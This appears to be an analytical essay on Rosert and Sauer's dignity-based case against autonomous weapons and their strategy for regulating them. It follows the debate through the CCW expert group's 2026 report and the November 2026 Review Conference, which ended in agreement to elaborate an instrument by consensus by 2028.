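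The last objection was that the CCW deals with IHL, where dignity is not a central concept. Rosert and Sauer conceded this but replied that the debate was wider than the CCW, that dignity appealed to states elsewhere in the UN, and that the process would probably leave the CCW anyway. Their point about other forums is sound, and they may even have conceded too much, since some CCW members had already taken up the dignity argument, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018). Their expectation that the process would leave the CCW is hard to reconcile with their 2020 article, in which they advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and reform it.

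### What the critics say

Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but would not base the case against them on dignity, because the word has too many meanings. People say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that nobody can lose it. Writers disagree about whether dignity is a right or the basis of all rights, and whether it belongs only to individuals or also to groups. Ideas of dignity differ between cultures and have changed over time.

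Rosert and Sauer answered that IHL is full of vague terms, including "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". That is true, but dignity has no battlefield test comparable to those lawyers have developed for some of these terms. Under the ICRC's test, for example, a civilian who joins in the fighting becomes a legitimate target only if the act does enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other.

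Sharkey's other criticism, that autonomous weapons are not unique in violating dignity, is harder to answer than the charge of vagueness. Sharkey reports that Pop, who wrote the ICRC post, considered two meanings of dignity. If dignity is the unconditional worth of a being that makes its own choices, any force that destroys a person's ability to choose violates it, whether or not a machine is involved. If dignity is a kind of rank that everyone now shares, being killed by a lesser entity might be an insult to it, but opponents of the weapons do not argue this. Pop suggested leaving the concept out of the debate.

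The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose work Sharkey also discusses, takes nearly the opposite position to Rosert and Sauer. He thinks the weapons may threaten the dignity of civilians, who could live in constant dread of an attack, but not that of soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Conscripts, however, often cannot opt out. But if Birnbacher is right about dread, the argument from dignity becomes an argument for protecting civilians, and it also applies to drones under human control.

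Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist, raised a practical problem in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote operation. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders will not know whether a person or a machine made the decision. Baker accepts that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, but thinks it a strange foundation for rules about something as crude as violence in war. He prefers pragmatic rules that self-interested states might obey. He also notes that China, in its submissions to the UN expert group, raised nearly all the usual objections to the weapons but not the one from dignity.

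Rosert and Sauer cited Baker but responded only on what dignity means. In their 2020 article, they then listed the same practical problem among the obstacles to stigmatising autonomous weapons, which may look just like remotely operated ones and leave no characteristic injury. This weakens their claim that dignity is the better message for a campaign, because a violation of dignity may leave nothing to photograph, while civilian deaths can provide the kind of vivid story that set off the protests against napalm.

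The most serious challenge to the argument from dignity is that autonomous weapons might save lives. Suppose that soldiers would kill fifteen civilians in an operation and an autonomous weapon only ten. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the view that restricting such a weapon would be ethically problematic, and that insisting on human control might preserve moral purity while causing greater harm. Rosert and Sauer held that delegating the decision to kill is unacceptable "under any circumstances", which commits them to accepting the five extra deaths, but they do not discuss this implication. A defender of a ban can still reply, on grounds of consequences rather than dignity, that the weapons may make wars more likely, so fewer deaths in each operation would not necessarily mean fewer deaths overall.

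Their absolute rule is also hard to reconcile with weapons already in service. Rosert and Sauer name the Patriot missile defence system, which can fire without human input, and say that the concern is about wider and more offensive uses, not such "legacy systems". But a Patriot battery can shoot down an aircraft with people on board, and if a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself, its age and purpose should not matter.

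Rosert and Sauer took the phrase "evil in themselves" from Sparrow (2016), who was himself more cautious. *Robots and respect* concluded that the theoretical basis for describing these weapons that way was weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, though still strong enough to justify a ban. Sharkey's advice to draw on several kinds of objection seems wisest, and Rosert and Sauer's willingness to use any valid argument allows for it. The debate has not settled on dignity since then. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, lists gaps in accountability and conformity with just-war principles alongside moral qualms about machines that kill.

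### Has better AI weakened the argument from distinction?

Rosert and Sauer's warning was partly about the debate and partly about the technology. They were right that people in the debate would keep promising more accurate machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the claim that well-programmed systems could apply international humanitarian law more consistently than soldiers, whose emotions lead to civilian deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was already making a version of this claim in 2009.

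The 2019 article shared the view that neither current nor foreseeable computers had the situational awareness and social understanding that the principle of distinction demands. As a general statement about AI, this is now outdated, since models can describe a scene and explain what the people in it are probably doing. But that does not show that a weapon can do this reliably through smoke, with a damaged sensor, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Settling the question would require error rates from combat for machines and soldiers facing similar targets.

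Whether an autonomous weapon can stay within the law also depends on where an army uses it. Baker noted that this is far easier to imagine when a machine defends a warship against attacking aircraft than when it picks out individual fighters in a crowded city. The argument from distinction is therefore likely to fail much earlier in settings where few civilians are present and soldiers are the ones who die.

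## How did Rosert and Sauer think autonomous weapons should be regulated, and what has happened since?

In their prize-winning 2020 article, *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer advised the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to put dignity first, to ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban, and to press the members of the CCW to decide by majority vote. By November 2026 far more states supported a treaty than in 2020. But the CCW still decided by consensus, and objections from Russia and the United States kept negotiations from starting.

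### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer asked how states might come to accept binding rules on autonomous weapons. They focused on the campaign against these weapons because nearly all governments credited it with getting the subject onto the UN's agenda, and because earlier campaigns had won treaties that militarily advanced states opposed. They compared it with the campaigns behind the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. States negotiated the laser ban inside the CCW and the landmine ban outside it.

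Rosert and Sauer took a checklist of three kinds of strategy from existing research on norms. Issue-related strategy means framing and grafting. Actor-related strategy concerns whom campaigners try to win over, including the public, governments and influential organisations such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Institution-related strategy concerns whether campaigners work within a forum's rules, try to change them or take the issue to another forum.

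In the 1970s, diplomats had considered laser weapons a future problem, less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea of a ban in 1986, and the ICRC followed in 1989. The ICRC held four expert meetings on the medical, psychological, technical and legal aspects instead of shaming governments in public. Supporters of a ban had a simple argument. The weapons would blind soldiers for life, doctors could not treat them, and anyone can imagine going blind. The United States first opposed a ban but later led the support for it, and states agreed on one before the weapons had reached the battlefield.

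Landmines were harder to ban because armies had long used them and considered them legal and indispensable. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals, photographed people who had lost limbs, and published lists of the states that objected to a ban. Studies also cast doubt on the military value of mines. More than a thousand organisations joined the movement. After a CCW conference produced only weak restrictions, Canada led separate negotiations that took fourteen months. A two-thirds majority could make decisions, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia did not take part.

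### What makes autonomous weapons a harder target

By May 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Rosert and Sauer found that it matched its predecessors in raising awareness, spreading expertise and building coalitions. They thought its weaknesses were how it described the issue and where it sought a treaty.

The name "killer robots" is memorable, but it makes the weapons sound like science fiction, so opponents of a treaty could call the talks premature. The same impression had held back the first attempt to ban laser weapons. Yet at least one weapon that Rosert and Sauer counted as fully autonomous was already in service. This was the Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target.

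A bigger difficulty is that autonomy is a function rather than a type of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any system, and soldiers may use it for some tasks and not for others. Unlike landmines, autonomous weapons also have no distinctive appearance and cause no distinctive injury, so campaigners had no iconic image or typical victim to show.

The campaign also lacked powerful allies. Only 30 CCW members supported a ban, Austria was the only EU country among them, and Norway and Canada, which had led earlier efforts, were fairly quiet. Rosert and Sauer thought 30 was too few because it was well short of the critical mass of about a third of all states. Yet in one of their own examples, only 25 states supported a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions at a CCW conference in 2006, and the ban still came two years later. They answered that the 25 had included several European middle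 powers and that support was visibly growing, which suggests that who the supporters were mattered more than how many there were.

Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that their comparison could not show which parts of a strategy matter most or which combinations are enough. But they went too far in saying it confirmed that the parts are necessary. The laser ban succeeded although the ICRC did not try to mobilise the public, so mass pressure cannot be essential. Both historical cases were also successes, although Rosert's doctoral research had shown how much a failed case adds. The article mentions a suitable one, depleted uranium, which the big organisations neglected and states never negotiated about.

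### A duty to keep human control

Rosert proposed the duty in her 2017 policy paper. A ban must specify which weapons it covers, and for autonomous weapons any such list would soon have gaps. A positive obligation, which requires states to do something, needs no list because it applies to every weapon. An army could then own a drone with an autonomous mode but would have to keep people in control of its attacks.

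Rosert and Sauer noted that the campaign had already begun to support a positive obligation in its 2019 paper on the elements of a future treaty, so that change cannot be credited to their article.

The weak point of the proposal is the word "meaningful". The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and Rosert and Sauer themselves called it "still quite fuzzy". If software picks a target and an operator has ten seconds to approve it, one government would call that human control and another would call it a formality. The proposed duty moves the argument from what an autonomous weapon is to what control is. That argument is better because it concerns things that armies can change, such as training, time limits and the area in which a weapon may operate, but it is no easier to settle. In September 2025 delegates at the CCW were still debating the meaning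 of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The term "context-appropriate" sensibly allows for stricter control in a city than at sea, but it could also let each army decide what its own situation requires.

The history of the laser ban is not encouraging either. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, regardless of the weapon used. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the American position won. Governments thus chose a narrow rule about a type of weapon over a broad rule about conduct. Rosert and Sauer describe the episode but do not apply it to their own proposal.

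They also thought that a good framing is simple, concrete and emotional, and that a call to codify meaningful human control is none of these. Campaigners can avoid this problem by keeping the ban as their slogan and putting the duty to maintain meaningful human control in the legal text.

### Voting instead of consensus

The CCW traditionally decides by consensus, though the convention does not strictly require it. Rosert and Sauer therefore suggested that supporters of a treaty contest this tradition and lobby for a majority vote. If the supporters succeeded, the talks could stay within the UN, and later efforts to restrict other weapons would benefit too.

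States that expect to lose a vote have good reason to defend consensus, and some supporters of a treaty may also hesitate to give it up, since they could be in the minority next time. A vote would not bind the losers, because each CCW member chooses which protocols to accept, so Russia could lose and keep building the weapons. The outcome would then differ little from a treaty negotiated elsewhere, except that the major powers would have taken part in the negotiations and might have weakened the text before voting against it.

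A treaty could influence the major powers even if they did not join it. Rosert and Sauer cite research suggesting that the landmine treaty leads states outside it to comply. But that influence depends on stigma, which they considered hard to attach to autonomous weapons, and recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that the influence can fail even among members.

States could also adopt a treaty in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Rosert and Sauer mention the Assembly as a place where governments discuss the weapons but do not examine it for that purpose. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted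 against it. But voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty, so fewer states would sign a treaty than voted for the resolution.

### What the expert group agreed

In 2023 the CCW's members told their expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft, known as the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted 66 CCW members among them.

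The July 2026 draft contained several prohibitions, and the ICRC (2026) specifically supported one of them. In another paper that August, the ICRC (2026) asked for a further ban, on systems that target people directly. Such a ban would protect soldiers as well as civilians, as the argument from dignity requires, but armies could still use autonomous weapons against missiles or vehicles.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough but only a mixed success as a definition. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, resulting in loss of life. Earlier versions, such as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling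 text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari thinks the looser wording matters because, in a network of sensors and launchers, one device may find the target, another confirm it and a third fire. If the devices swap roles as the situation changes, nobody can say in advance which of them make up the weapon.

Sari's analysis supports Rosert and Sauer's view that autonomy does not fit into a category of weapon. The definition solves one problem by depending on what a system can do, so a drone that can switch between remote and autonomous operation would seem to fall under it even while a person is flying it. But it covers only attacks that kill, although Rosert and Sauer had warned that autonomy raises serious questions even when nobody dies. In the terms of Rosert's earlier research, a rule limited to lethal systems could have a permissive effect, making autonomous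 weapons that injure people look acceptable.

The report's safeguards are weaker than those in the drafts. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), Yu relays an account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the last fifteen hours of talks and deleted a requirement that armies operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way. The Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 also reported, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("AI weapons with a lower threshold for 'human control': a disaster?"), that phrases on human control and protection had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticised the report for not reflecting all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

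### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 22 October 2026, 50 states called for negotiations on a fixed timetable. Ireland led the group, which included Brazil, Mexico, Italy, France and Germany. The group wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites a report in the *Guardian*. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign put the number of states supporting a binding instrument at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

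Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was whittled down. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, so he is not a neutral observer, but his account follows the changes in wording closely. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, diplomats tried "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone.

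States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The wording that Løvold quotes does not mention human control or dignity, and the reference to prohibitions was among the last things removed. The task now requires consensus, which Rosert and Sauer had hoped to replace, so any of the CCW's 128 members can still stop the instrument from being binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, spoke of a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty.

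### Was the campaign's strategy the problem?

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist cited by Rosert and Sauer, puts less weight than they do on how campaigners present their case and emphasises the large organisations that decide which causes receive attention. Her account explains why autonomous weapons became a political issue only after Human Rights Watch took them up in 2012 and 2013. It cannot explain the present deadlock, because Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both want binding rules.

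Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms also grow out of what armies do. When armies develop and use systems that leave less to the operator, they may establish a standard of acceptable control before any treaty exists. If Bode and Huelss are right, two more years of talks will favour the states that are already building the weapons. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Such use makes it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but it also means that governments could lose weapons they already have if a treaty restricts them.

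Military value is a simpler explanation, and probably a large part of the truth. Autonomous weapons can keep working without a radio link and react faster than a person can give orders. Rosert and Sauer list these advantages but do not count them among the obstacles facing the campaign against the weapons. Campaigners against landmines could cite studies that questioned whether mines were much use in war. Opponents of autonomous weapons would find it hard to make the same case, because the weapons' main attraction is their speed.

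The growth in support since 2020 also suggests that strategy was not the main obstacle. The 30 states wanted a ban and the 98 wanted a binding instrument of some kind, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but a clear majority at the conference backed negotiations and still did not get them. The campaign's turn towards human control may have helped to win that majority, although nobody has shown that it did. A better message could not have overcome a Russian veto, so Rosert and Sauer's advice on voting looks more important today than their advice on framing.

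Rosert and Sauer's case for staying in the CCW has weakened. In 2020 they opposed moving the talks elsewhere because there were too few supporters and no influential state was leading them, but they said only that the time had not come "yet". Ireland and Brazil are now among the leaders, and France and Germany have joined the call for negotiations inside the CCW. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere, and the conditions Rosert and Sauer set also support a move. It is less certain that all 50 governments would follow, because calling for negotiations in the CCW does not commit France or Germany to a treaty that the United States rejects.
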